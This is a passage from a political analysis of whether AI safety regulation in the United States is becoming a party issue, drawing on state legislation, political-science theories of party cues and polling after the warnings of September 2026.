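New York's RAISE Act shows that a bill can focus explicitly on catastrophe without losing Republican support. It required the largest AI developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, review them annually and disclose safety incidents. Its two sponsors, both Democrats, promoted it by warning about biological attacks and society losing control of AI (New York State Senate).

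New York's Senate passed the state's frontier model bill on June 12, 2025, by a "near-unanimous vote", according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Republicans held about a third of the seats, so most of them must have voted for it. The bill already contained its main safety requirements, which makes this much better evidence of bipartisan support than California's 37–0 vote. But New York's senators voted almost three weeks before the US Senate's 99–1 vote, and before the White House began pressing state legislators over individual bills.

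In the same session, New York's Senate passed a separate bill against discrimination by AI systems, which died in the Assembly (City & State (2025)). We would expect this if new dangers are easier to legislate on than old disputes about bias. But party conflict can't be the main reason here, since Democrats controlled both chambers. The discrimination bill would probably have affected many more businesses than the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) notes that such bills usually cover any organisation that uses AI, while the RAISE Act covered only the largest developers.

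New York later enacted a version of the RAISE Act. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, signed a law modelled on those of California and New York. He said Congress and the president had failed to act because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

### The White House stops a Utah bill

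Utah has come closer than any other Republican state to passing a similar law. HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and would have protected whistleblowers (Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026)). A House committee approved it unanimously.

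On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah's Republican leaders a one-sentence memo calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)). Within days the House majority leader, also a Republican, moved to put the bill on hold, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). A local child-safety advocate said the memo had created enough confusion to "doom" the bill (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)).

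In the same session, the House passed another Fiefia bill that required chatbots to remind children every hour that they were not talking to a human (PYMNTS). Both bills had the same sponsor and went before the same Republican majority, so the White House's opposition is the most likely reason for the different results, though the bill it opposed might have failed on the floor anyway.

Fiefia had also tried something close to subsystem shopping. He combined rules for frontier models with child protection, and in the floor debate he told the story of a teenager who had died after using a chatbot. The bill also relied on disclosure. A commentary in the conservative *Washington Examiner* defended it because it created no new agency or right to sue (Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026)). HB 286 avoided most of the triggers in Jacobson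 and colleagues' framework. But that framework, which they built from cases before 2023, has no separate category for a president telling his party's state legislators to drop a bill.

### DeSantis and the Florida House

Florida's "AI Bill of Rights", often cited as another example of Republican conflict over AI, has little to do with AI safety. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican who opposes Trump's efforts to limit state AI laws, wanted to protect Floridians, "especially minors", from large technology companies (Governor of Florida (2026)). His bill would have required parental consent for children's accounts on companion chatbots, let parents see the conversations, and restricted state contracts with certain AI companies.

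The Florida Senate passed an AI Bill of Rights 35–2 in March 2026 (AI Law Wiki's *Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026* (2026)), so most Republican senators must have voted for it. The Republican-led House refused to take it up. Governor Ron DeSantis called a special session in April, and the Senate passed the bill again, but the House dropped it on the first day.

House Speaker Daniel Perez argued, as did the White House, that AI policy belongs at the federal level (WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*). He also objected that nobody had filed a bill before the session began (Mitchell (2026), in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*). But the House had been fighting with DeSantis over many subjects, and it rejected his vaccine bill on the same day. Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026)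 attributes both defeats to DeSantis's fading influence. The House might well have passed the same AI bill for a governor it liked.

### Which harms each party's states choose

States take an interest in AI whichever party controls them. In 2025 MultiState was tracking 1,054 AI bills across all 50 states. Earlier research cited by Jacobson and colleagues found that one-party control of a state's government did not explain which states adopted AI laws, and that unemployment and inflation explained more.

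The choice of harms looks more partisan:

| Harm | States run by Democrats | States run by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Utah bill stalled after the White House memo |
| Children and chatbots | California law on companion chatbots (2025) | Bills passed the Utah House and the Florida Senate |
| Work and hiring | Laws in Illinois (2019, 2021) and California (2026) | None among these cases |
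| Bias | Colorado insurance law (2021); New York bill failed | Idaho dropped its anti-bias requirement (2019) |

State officials divide by party most clearly over work and bias. When Newsom signed a group of AI bills in September 2026, his office presented them mainly as protections for workers (Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026)). Children's safety is less partisan, since states led by both parties have acted on it. These are prominent cases, and counting every AI law by subject and party control would be a better test. Legislators also choose subjects that governors will accept. Levy reports that they had retreated from broad bills on bias, which governors had vetoed or derailed, to narrower ones on children, employers and catastrophes (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)).

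The three states that have passed laws on catastrophic risk are all run by Democrats, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists the same three. But they are among the six most populous states, and California is home to most of the leading AI companies, so party may not be the only reason they acted first. Utah's committee vote suggests that some Republican legislators would pass such a law if the president didn't oppose it. Trump has much less influence over Democratic legislators, so his opposition may make state laws divide more by party than legislators' own views do. The difference between Republican and Democratic states might shrink under a president who supported these laws or ignored them.

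In November 2026 the National Governors Association, which includes governors of both parties, proposed that federal rules cover national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*). Under that division, Congress would probably take over most of the work on catastrophic risk, and the states would keep the subjects where their parties' priorities differ most.

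## How do new issues become party issues?

Political scientists have two well-known explanations of partisan sorting. In one, politicians divide over an issue and their supporters change their minds to match. In the other, voters keep their views and change parties once they can see where each party stands. Alternatively, the parties may absorb a new issue into an argument they were already having.

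### Leaders first, voters four years later

Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, studied how racial desegregation became a party issue. They used roll-call votes to score the two parties in Congress for each year from 1945 to 1980 and compared the scores with surveys of voters.

At first, Republicans in Congress were more liberal on race than Democrats, whose party was disproportionately southern. The Senate began to change in 1959, after liberal Democrats had replaced many racially liberal northern Republicans. Most voters still hadn't noticed in 1960, when a survey asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing. In that survey, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 56% saw no difference. Voters' own views on race did not begin to line up with their party until 1963, when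 the Kennedy administration embraced the civil rights movement's program.

Carmines and Stimson call this process issue evolution. Politicians in the two parties move apart on an issue, voters notice the difference, and people with strong views on the issue come to like one party and dislike the other. The opinions of the two parties' supporters diverge only after that. In their time-series model, changes in the Senate predicted changes among voters four years later, and changes in the House predicted them two years later, with coefficients of 0.12 and 0.13. When they added voters' feelings about the parties to the model, the coefficients fell to −0.02 and 0.04, neither distinguishable from zero. We would expect this if politicians influenced voters only by changing how voters felt about the parties. But the lags are estimated from one issue and 15 surveys. Carmines and Stimson also think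 that most issues never reach the wider public, and that the ones that do are almost impossible to identify in advance.

On this account, AI is at an early stage of becoming a party issue. In AP-NORC's September survey, trust in the parties on AI was split about as evenly as the 1960 answers on race, although trusting a party is different from knowing its position. If AI followed the same timetable, a divide that opened in the Senate in 2027 would reach voters around 2031. Desegregation also shows that parties can swap sides, so Republicans could become the party less worried about AI even though they used to be more worried.

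### Voters who change party instead of changing their minds

Abramowitz and Saunders (2005), in *Exploring the Bases of Partisanship in the American Electorate*, argue that ideology drives party loyalty more than party loyalty drives ideology. From 1972 to 2004, the share of conservative white southerners who identified as Republicans rose from 39% to 80%, while the average position of all white southerners on a seven-point ideology scale stayed near 4.5. If the Republican Party had persuaded its new supporters to become conservative, that average should have moved to the right. The Republican share also rose among conservative Catholics over the same period, from 48% to 82%.

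Abramowitz and Saunders also used a survey of 597 people interviewed in both 1992 and 1996. Among the white respondents, ideology in 1992 helped predict party in 1996, even after controlling for party in 1992, but party in 1992 did not significantly predict ideology in 1996. The sample was small, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of party.

The two accounts overlap more than this suggests, because voters can't pick the party that suits them until politicians have made the choice clear. The share of Americans who could place themselves on the ideology scale and put the Democrats to the left of the Republicans rose from 48% in 1972 to 67% in 1996. Adams, in *Abortion*, found that abortion fits the theory of issue evolution, but part of his evidence is that people changed party to match their views.

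Kyle Saunders has since applied the argument to AI in *AIPolitics 18* (Saunders 2026). If leaders drive sorting, he writes, the parties' positions on AI will be whatever leaders decide. If voters drive it, which is the view he favours, people will end up in the party that matches their existing commitments on technology, regulation and lost jobs, regardless of who runs AI policy at the time.

The second view is hard to apply to AI safety because it depends on voters who have settled opinions on an issue and care enough about it to change party. The Annenberg and Navigator surveys suggest that few voters feel that way about AI so far. Voters are much more likely to judge AI by a settled opinion about something else, such as big business.

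In the third account, the existing party divide absorbs new issues. Lee and Schutte (2017), in *Elite-level issue dynamics*, found that most of the issues they studied became more partisan this way, though abortion and gun control were more distinctive. Dolan similarly suggests that AI will become part of current political debates rather than create a new political spectrum. If so, the parties' positions on AI safety will depend on which existing debate it joins. Treating it as a question of business regulation would favour a Democratic position, but treating it as a question of national security might not. The four triggers that Jacobson and colleagues found in state legislatures could help determine which debate it joins.

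### How far a party label moves opinion

The leader-first account depends on people changing their minds when they learn what their party's leaders think. Researchers can test this in survey experiments by telling only some respondents, chosen at random, what the leaders think.

In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt asked Americans in January 2021 about five policies, including foreign aid and single-payer health care. For each policy, some people saw where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood, always on opposite sides, and others did not. Seeing the leaders' positions moved people about half a point toward their own side's leader on a seven-point scale. When the 773 people who finished the study answered again three days later, about half the effect remained, although the estimate was imprecise (10% to 84%).

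Half a point is probably a high estimate, because Tappin and Hewitt deliberately chose policies on which earlier research had found at least moderate effects. They also cite an experiment in which a much smaller effect had disappeared ten days later. Party cues in real news seem to have less influence than a bare party label. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, tested two versions of each of 70 news articles about political proposals on 12,177 Americans, one with the original party cues and one without. The cues had mostly modest effects.

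Party cues also work better on some issues than on others. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) reports that information about a policy weakens party cues, but that thinking harder does not. According to *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?*, people follow these cues less on issues they consider important. Both findings suggest that opinion on AI safety is vulnerable to party cues, since most voters know little about the bills and rank other issues higher. However, Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found that people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists or donors had influenced its position. A leader who opposed AI rules after taking the industry's money might therefore persuade fewer supporters.

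Most experiments on AI itself were designed to answer other questions. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomly varied both the content of messages about AI and who delivered them, but the messages were about racial bias, automation and the social effects of chatbots, not loss of control. The Institute for Family Studies randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, and found that Trump voters and Harris voters both responded well to candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. But that experiment measured how a position affects voters' opinion of a politician, which is the reverse of how a cue works.

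People can also come to see an AI system itself as partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive than it was to people who saw a neutral message.

### A small model of cue-taking

In a simple model, these seemingly small effects can add up to a large party gap. Suppose the same share p of each party supports an AI safety rule, so the gap starts at zero. This is realistic for at least one rule. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that 72% of both Democrats and Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's June poll supported mandatory safety tests before release.

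Now Democratic leaders endorse the rule and Republican leaders oppose it. A share h of each party's supporters hear their leaders' position, and a share f of those who hear it adopt it, whatever they thought before. Everyone else stays put. Then:

Democratic support = p + hf(1 − p)

Republican support = p − hfp

Party gap = hf

The gap is the share of supporters who hear the cue multiplied by the share of those who follow it. It doesn't depend on how popular the rule was at first. If 50% of supporters hear the cue and 20% of those follow it, the gap is 10 points. If 80% hear it and 50% of those follow it, the gap is 40 points.

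A rule's popularity does affect which party's voters change their views more. When 72% support a rule, its opponents have many more people to win over than its supporters do, so in the case with a 40-point gap between the parties, Republican support falls by 29 points while Democratic support rises by only 11. If the parties are equal in size, national support drops from 72% to 63%. On foreign policy, Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders (2016) argue that the effect of a cue depends on how opinion was distributed beforehand.

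If Republican leaders are divided, only a share q of the Republicans who would follow a cue hear opposition, and the rest hear support. The gap then shrinks to hfq, so an even split halves it. But Republican voters may not weigh their leaders equally. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarizes a Politico experiment in which Trump's endorsement had a bigger effect than Republican lawmakers' endorsements, and more than twice the effect on some measures. If Trump opposed the rule, a senator supported it, and voters gave Trump's view twice the weight, q would be two-thirds.

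| Leaders' positions | h | f | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | – | – | 72.0% | 72.0% | 0 points |
| Parties opposed, weak cue | 0.5 | 0.2 | 74.8% | 64.8% | 10 points |
| Parties opposed, strong cue | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40 points |
| Strong cue, Republicans evenly divided | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.2% | 63.2% | 20 points |
| Strong cue, Republicans divided, Trump counts double | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.2% | 56.5% | 26.7 points |
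| Strong cue, Republican messages cancel out | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.2% | 72.0% | 11.2 points |

In the last row, Republicans who hear both sides keep their own opinion, so the whole gap comes from Democrats. In all three versions, a majority of Republican voters therefore still favour the rule when Republican leaders are divided, but not when they are united.

Tappin and Hewitt's result gives a rough value for f. Everyone in the treatment group saw the cue, so h was 1. If each party moves half a point in opposite directions, they end up one point apart on a scale with a six-point range, so f is about 0.17. After three days it would be about 0.08. A single cue therefore can't produce a 40-point gap, but ten cues would produce a gap of about 57 points if each one permanently converted 8% of the people who had not yet followed. This is a high estimate of the leaders' influence, because the effects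 may fade completely and some people will never follow.

### Climate change took decades

The Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a March Pew survey in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change. This 56-point gap is well established, as it has been at least 51 points throughout the ten years Pew has asked the question.

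Public concern about an issue can grow even as the parties divide over it, as Gallup's polling on climate change shows. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, so the gap has grown from 34 points to 58, mostly because more Democrats became worried. In 2026 the national figure was 44%, among the highest since 1989, even though the Republican figure had fallen to a record low of 6%.

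Politicians and organised interests both helped create the gap, but researchers disagree about how. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that Republican voters were reacting against Democratic leaders. The Breakthrough Institute questions the better-known "Merchants of Doubt" account, which blames conservative think tanks and industry groups for spreading or paying for misinformation.

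Either way, voters took their views from political messages. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many conservatives reject a scientific consensus. The amount of political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. This supports the leader-first account for climate, but shows that leaders' rhetoric doesn't explain every divide over science.

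If the model included backlash, a gap could open without any Republican leader speaking. In a version of the strong-cue case where Republican leaders stay silent and one in ten of the Republicans who hear the Democrats' position reject the rule because of it, the gap would be about 17 points. AI safety advocates who win loud support from only one party may therefore lose some voters in the other.

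As with climate change, experts warn of future harm from AI, preventing it would cost a wealthy industry money now, and Democrats are more eager to regulate. But the biggest AI laboratories have publicly warned about their own products, which oil companies did not do. Well-known Republicans such as Hawley also want binding rules, so Republican voters hear more than one message.

### COVID-19 took months

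In mid-March 2020, as Trump declared a national emergency, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that the coronavirus was a major threat to the health of the US population. By July, the shares had risen to 85% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans, widening the gap from 26 points to 39.

Opposing messages from leaders explain the gap better than voter-led sorting or geography. Trump played down the danger of the virus and pressed for businesses to reopen, while Democratic politicians generally defended restrictions. Nearly everyone was following the news, so h was close to 1, and people heard the cues every day. Voter-led sorting can't explain much of the gap, because very few people change party in four months. Geography might explain some of the early gap, because the first big outbreaks hit Democratic cities such as New York, but by July the virus was spreading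 quickly through Republican-leaning states in the South and the gap had widened.

The four-year lag that Carmines and Stimson found is therefore not fixed. In a national emergency, the whole sequence can happen within weeks, particularly if the president takes a side, and Trump's "hoax" statement about AI was as direct a cue as voters are likely to get. As with COVID-19, most people can't judge the danger of AI for themselves and have to decide whom to trust.

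COVID-19 rules closed schools and churches and required masks, so opponents had grievances of their own before any politician encouraged them. An AI safety law that required testing by a handful of companies would change almost nobody's daily life, but a ban on popular AI products after an accident might create similar grievances.

### China and children's safety stayed cross-cutting

Some prominent issues have not split along party lines. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that Republicans and Democrats both distrust China to regulate AI effectively. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or face a ban. About 93% of the Republicans who voted and 76% of the Democrats were in favour.

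The direction of that 17-point gap is surprising, because Trump had come out against the bill a few days earlier. Although he was about to become the party's presidential nominee, his opposition moved at most 15 House Republicans to vote no. Republican politicians had spent years calling China a threat and evidently did not want to reverse themselves. A party's existing commitments can outweigh a cue from its leader, although Trump was out of office and could not veto the bill.

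Children's online safety has had even broader support. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, with two Republicans and one Democrat against. Despite this support, the bill did not become law because the House never voted on it. Protecting children from AI has similar support. The Institute for Family Studies found that about 80% of voters wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, with strong support in both parties.

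Both issues have a villain whom neither party wants to defend, either a rival government or a company that harms children. This is only partly true of AI safety. Nobody campaigns for losing control of AI, but many politicians defend the companies and the race for technological leadership. Rivalry with China can also work against safety rules, since anything that slows American laboratories can appear to help Chinese ones. Unlike a development pause, export controls and testing for foreign threats fit this precedent well, which may be why Republicans supported them more than Democrats did in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

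### Does attention make an issue partisan anyway?

Some people who work on AI safety think advocates can do little to prevent sorting, because American politics turns nearly every issue that voters care about into a party fight. They think AI safety will become partisan once it is prominent enough. If they are right, Congress should pass safety laws while few voters are watching.

The model partly supports them. With more attention, more people hear the cues, which raises h. People are also harder to sway on issues they think important, so f should fall, but perhaps not by enough to offset the rise in h. If h rose from 0.3 to 0.8 and f fell from 0.3 to 0.15, the gap would still grow from 9 points to 12.

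In this model, however, attention can create a gap only if leaders disagree. The Kids Online Safety Act was prominent, but senators of both parties wanted credit for it. A gap also doesn't need constant attention to last. Carmines and Stimson found that voters kept dividing over race in the 1970s, after the issue had lost its prominence. The objection therefore holds only if attention gives leaders a reason to disagree.

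Issues sometimes become partisan as they become more prominent. A party gains little from an issue when its rival takes the same position, and journalists are more likely to cover a fight than an agreement. But a party takes a risk when it opposes a rule that 72% of its own voters support, and the risk grows as those voters pay more attention. Prominence seems to make party leaders' choice of position matter more without determining which position they choose.

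The polls can't yet show whether the objection is right, because most of the rise in AI's prominence in 2026 came after Annenberg's summer survey. If it is right, the party gap on Annenberg's question about whether government has done too little to regulate AI should be clearly wider in 2027.

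## Did the parties divide over the warnings of September 2026?

Party leaders divided over the warnings. President Trump called the danger a hoax, while Democratic leaders demanded action. But more than a dozen Republican members of Congress publicly disagreed with the president, and most Republican voters still told pollsters that safety should come first. Republican voters were far less likely than Democrats to call AI's risks very serious, though part of that gap probably opened before September.

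The episode is the clearest test so far of how cues from political leaders affect views on AI safety. Earlier party fights over AI were mostly about state laws, children or data centers. This one was about whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and the president took a side in a one-word statement.

### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned shortly before September 11. A senior Anthropic researcher, apparently Coxon, had warned of a roughly 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). On September 11, *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), from the Miami television station WPLG, reported that some members of Congress were warning about AI risks, while Trump largely dismissed the concerns.

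The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down so safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with him, according to the Associated Press' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Basu also lists Google's leaders among those calling for restraint.

On September 13, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". On television the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution". He proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the laboratories.

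Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026)). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called a meeting for September 15 to decide what the party should do.

Trump then wrote on Truth Social that the fears were a hoax and that managing AI took only a "High IQ" president. Johnson defended him and said the election was 49 days away, so the post must have appeared by about September 15. The House passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs that week and went home. Trump had not softened his position by September 25, when Gold (2026) contrasted his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

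Barack Obama had advised Democrats to campaign on AI before Trump's post. At an event with Jeffries in the week before Trump's trip to Ireland, Obama said he would offer voters a plan for safety, a plan to protect children and concrete answers on lost jobs. Trump's post therefore can't have made AI a campaign issue for Democrats, but it gave them an opponent on safety, which until then had been the issue on Obama's list that divided the parties least.

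### The case for not slowing down

Journalists often call Trump's allies in this argument accelerationists, because they want AI development to go faster. Many are Silicon Valley investors. Their main argument is that an American slowdown might only let China build very powerful AI first. If somebody is going to build it, they would rather it were the United States. Trump added that winning the race would itself help deal with the risks. Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, made a similar case in the conservative *Washington Examiner* and accused Democrats of marching "in lockstep" behind the laboratories.

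The accelerationists also doubt the laboratories' motives. The companies asking for rules are in the lead, and a company with a large legal department can follow complicated rules more easily than a new rival can. David Sacks argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic really think the frontier is moving too fast, they can slow down on their own without using Washington to hold back their competitors.

Sacks's challenge fits badly with the argument about China. If the United States would be foolish to slow down alone because China would take the lead, then Anthropic would be foolish to slow down alone because OpenAI would. A laboratory can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Accelerationists can oppose a law requiring a slowdown without contradicting themselves, since Congress can bind American companies but not Chinese ones. But they can't treat the laboratories' failure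 to slow down on their own as proof that the warnings are insincere.

The suspicion that companies want rules that hurt their rivals is harder to settle, because a company might give the same speech whether it was frightened or greedy. The details of the rules companies ask for would be better evidence. A licence that every developer needed would protect the leading companies, whereas the FRONTIER Act's safety plans and audits would mostly burden them.

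In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republicans on Capitol Hill who dismissed the warnings as a money grab. They seemed to trust the technology more than the companies selling it. A Republican can therefore reject the warnings as corporate self-interest without defending big technology companies, which makes Trump's position easier to hold than it first appears.

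### Republicans who disagreed

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) that they took AI's risks seriously. Thom Tillis, who had cast the lone vote to keep the state-law moratorium in 2025, said, "It's not a hoax." Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina agreed, and Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned against being "cavalier". John Kennedy spoke of AI systems becoming something like an independent species that no longer works for people, which he called "The Terminator risk". Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota described the president's stance as "the least popular position in America".

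A dozen is only about 5% of the Republicans in Congress, and reporters are more likely to hear from members who want to talk. Talking to a reporter is also less risky than voting against the president. Tillis was retiring, so he had little to fear from Trump. According to MS NOW, Republicans who agreed that their party shouldn't adopt Trump's position were struggling to say what its position should be instead.

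Even so, some Republicans with something to lose also dissented. John Thune had to work with Trump on everything else, yet the day after Trump's remarks in Ireland, Thune said of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", and he and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating the technology. By October 2, Politico had reported that Hawley's "populist push" had exposed a split in the party, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

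Mike Rogers, the Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had persuaded him that AI development must slow down so that government could catch up. He was seven weeks from an election in a swing state and had strong reason to say what swing voters wanted to hear. His statement is therefore weak evidence of his private views but rather good evidence of what he thought would be popular in Michigan, and Cramer's remark was also about popularity.

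Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon joined Bernie Sanders in urging the government to slow the AI race. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, thought this was perhaps the strangest sight of the week. Republican voters who followed the news therefore heard both sides from people they might trust. Cue theory predicts a smaller party gap when a party's leaders are divided in this way.

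Johnson said Trump was only telling people that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". That is compatible with a 10% chance of extinction, which leaves a 90% chance of survival. On Johnson's reading, a Republican could agree with the president about the hoax and still vote for mandatory testing.

### How the voters answered

*Trump and AI*, a poll of likely voters on September 15 and 16, was very well timed for this question. It found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy. The gap came from the 42% who weren't sure about his AI policy. Only 18% disapproved of it, fewer than the 23% who disapproved of his presidency overall.

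Many Republicans didn't know where Trump stood on AI. Asked what he put first, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. The poll was taken within days of the "hoax" post, so the cue had apparently reached fewer than half of the voters most likely to follow it. Trump had also sent mixed signals by mentioning guardrails in Ireland and setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models in June.

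Suppose 80% of Republicans would have put safety first if Trump had stayed silent, the same share as among Democrats. In the small model of cue-taking, if 42% of them received his cue and 17% of those followed it, the rate implied by Tappin and Hewitt's experiment, support would fall to 0.80 × (1 − 0.42 × 0.17), or about 74%. The poll found 73%. The margin of error for Republicans alone was around 6 points, so the close match is mostly luck, and Trump's cue could have worked as the model predicts without showing up clearly in a poll of this size.

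Other polls from the following weeks found larger gaps:

| Answer | Poll, 2026 | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | 73% | 80% | 7 points |
| Want stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 61% | 80% | 19 points |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 54% | 76% | 22 points |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | YouGov, September 18–21 | 29% | 53% | 24 points |
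| Approve of Trump's AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | 40% | 4% | 36 points |

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against the view that the parties agree about the danger. Only two months earlier, in July, a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) had found almost no gap, with 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considering AI at least somewhat risky for society.

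"Very serious" is a higher threshold than "at least somewhat risky", and a low threshold can hide differences between the parties because nearly everyone meets it. But this isn't enough to explain the contrast if worry follows a bell curve of the same width in both parties. For 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans to meet the higher threshold, the average Democrat must be about 0.6 standard deviations more worried than the average Republican. If 85% of Democrats meet the lower threshold, only about 66% of Republicans should then meet it, but the July survey found 84%.

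So the height of the bar doesn't explain the difference. The parties may have moved apart between July and late September, or the two surveys may have measured different things. The assumption that worry varies equally widely within each party could also be wrong. Perhaps nearly all Republicans are mildly worried, whereas Democrats range from mildly worried to very frightened. In that case, party would make little difference to whether people accept a modest rule, but a good deal of difference to whether they demand a drastic one.

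### China divides voters more than the danger does

The September Politico poll does not break down its 63% by party, and the figure depends heavily on wording. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Quinnipiac found in September that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. "Likely", "a real possibility" and "concerned" are very different standards, so the rise from 27% to 63% to 73% does not measure growing fear.

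Not all of these people are thinking of runaway AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Comparing the Quinnipiac and Politico polls is more useful for understanding where a party line might form. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. But Politico's respondents were split when the question mentioned possibly falling behind. Americans seem quite willing to accept slower AI, but much less so if it means losing the lead.

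Trump's voters were especially keen to keep that lead. Members of Congress split over the same question, and a headline in Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026) quoted the fear that "China's going to eat our lunch". If Republican leaders want to turn their voters against AI safety rules, the China argument therefore looks like a much better cue than the word "hoax", because voters can accept it and still believe in the danger.

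### Neither party owns the issue

Polls differed on which party voters preferred on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll found a small Republican lead, while Rasmussen Reports found a large Democratic one. The difference probably came from a mix of answer options, sampling error and the Democrats' general popularity that autumn.

In April, Fox News (2026) asked voters to choose between the parties on AI, and they picked the Democrats by 51% to 46%. In September, AP-NORC also let people say that neither party could do a good job, and the Democrats led by 23% to 21%. Among people who named a party, 52% or 53% chose the Democrats in both polls. Offering "neither" makes a lead look smaller even if nobody's preference between the parties has changed.

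It also shows that voters' preference for their own party is weak. The Fox poll offered only the two parties, and 84% of Republicans chose their own while 13% chose the Democrats. When AP-NORC didn't require respondents to choose between the parties, only about half of each party's supporters chose their own. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 33% of voters in NBC's March poll considered both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them, for a total of 57%.

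A poll's answer options can shrink a lead but can't easily reverse it, while chance can reverse a small one. The margin of error on a 5-point lead in a poll of 1,000 people is about 6 points, so an evenly divided public could produce a Republican edge in one survey and a Democratic edge in the next.

Rasmussen's result is too large to dismiss that way, but much of it may reflect the Democrats' general lead. Around the same time, Rasmussen had Democrats 8 points ahead in its midterm forecast and leading on national security, traditionally a strong issue for Republicans. To show that Democrats have a particular advantage on AI, a pollster would have to find that their lead on AI is larger than their overall lead.

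Democrats hadn't gained much from Trump's unpopularity either. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, nearly three times the share who trusted Democrats more on the issue.

### Did the warnings change anyone's mind?

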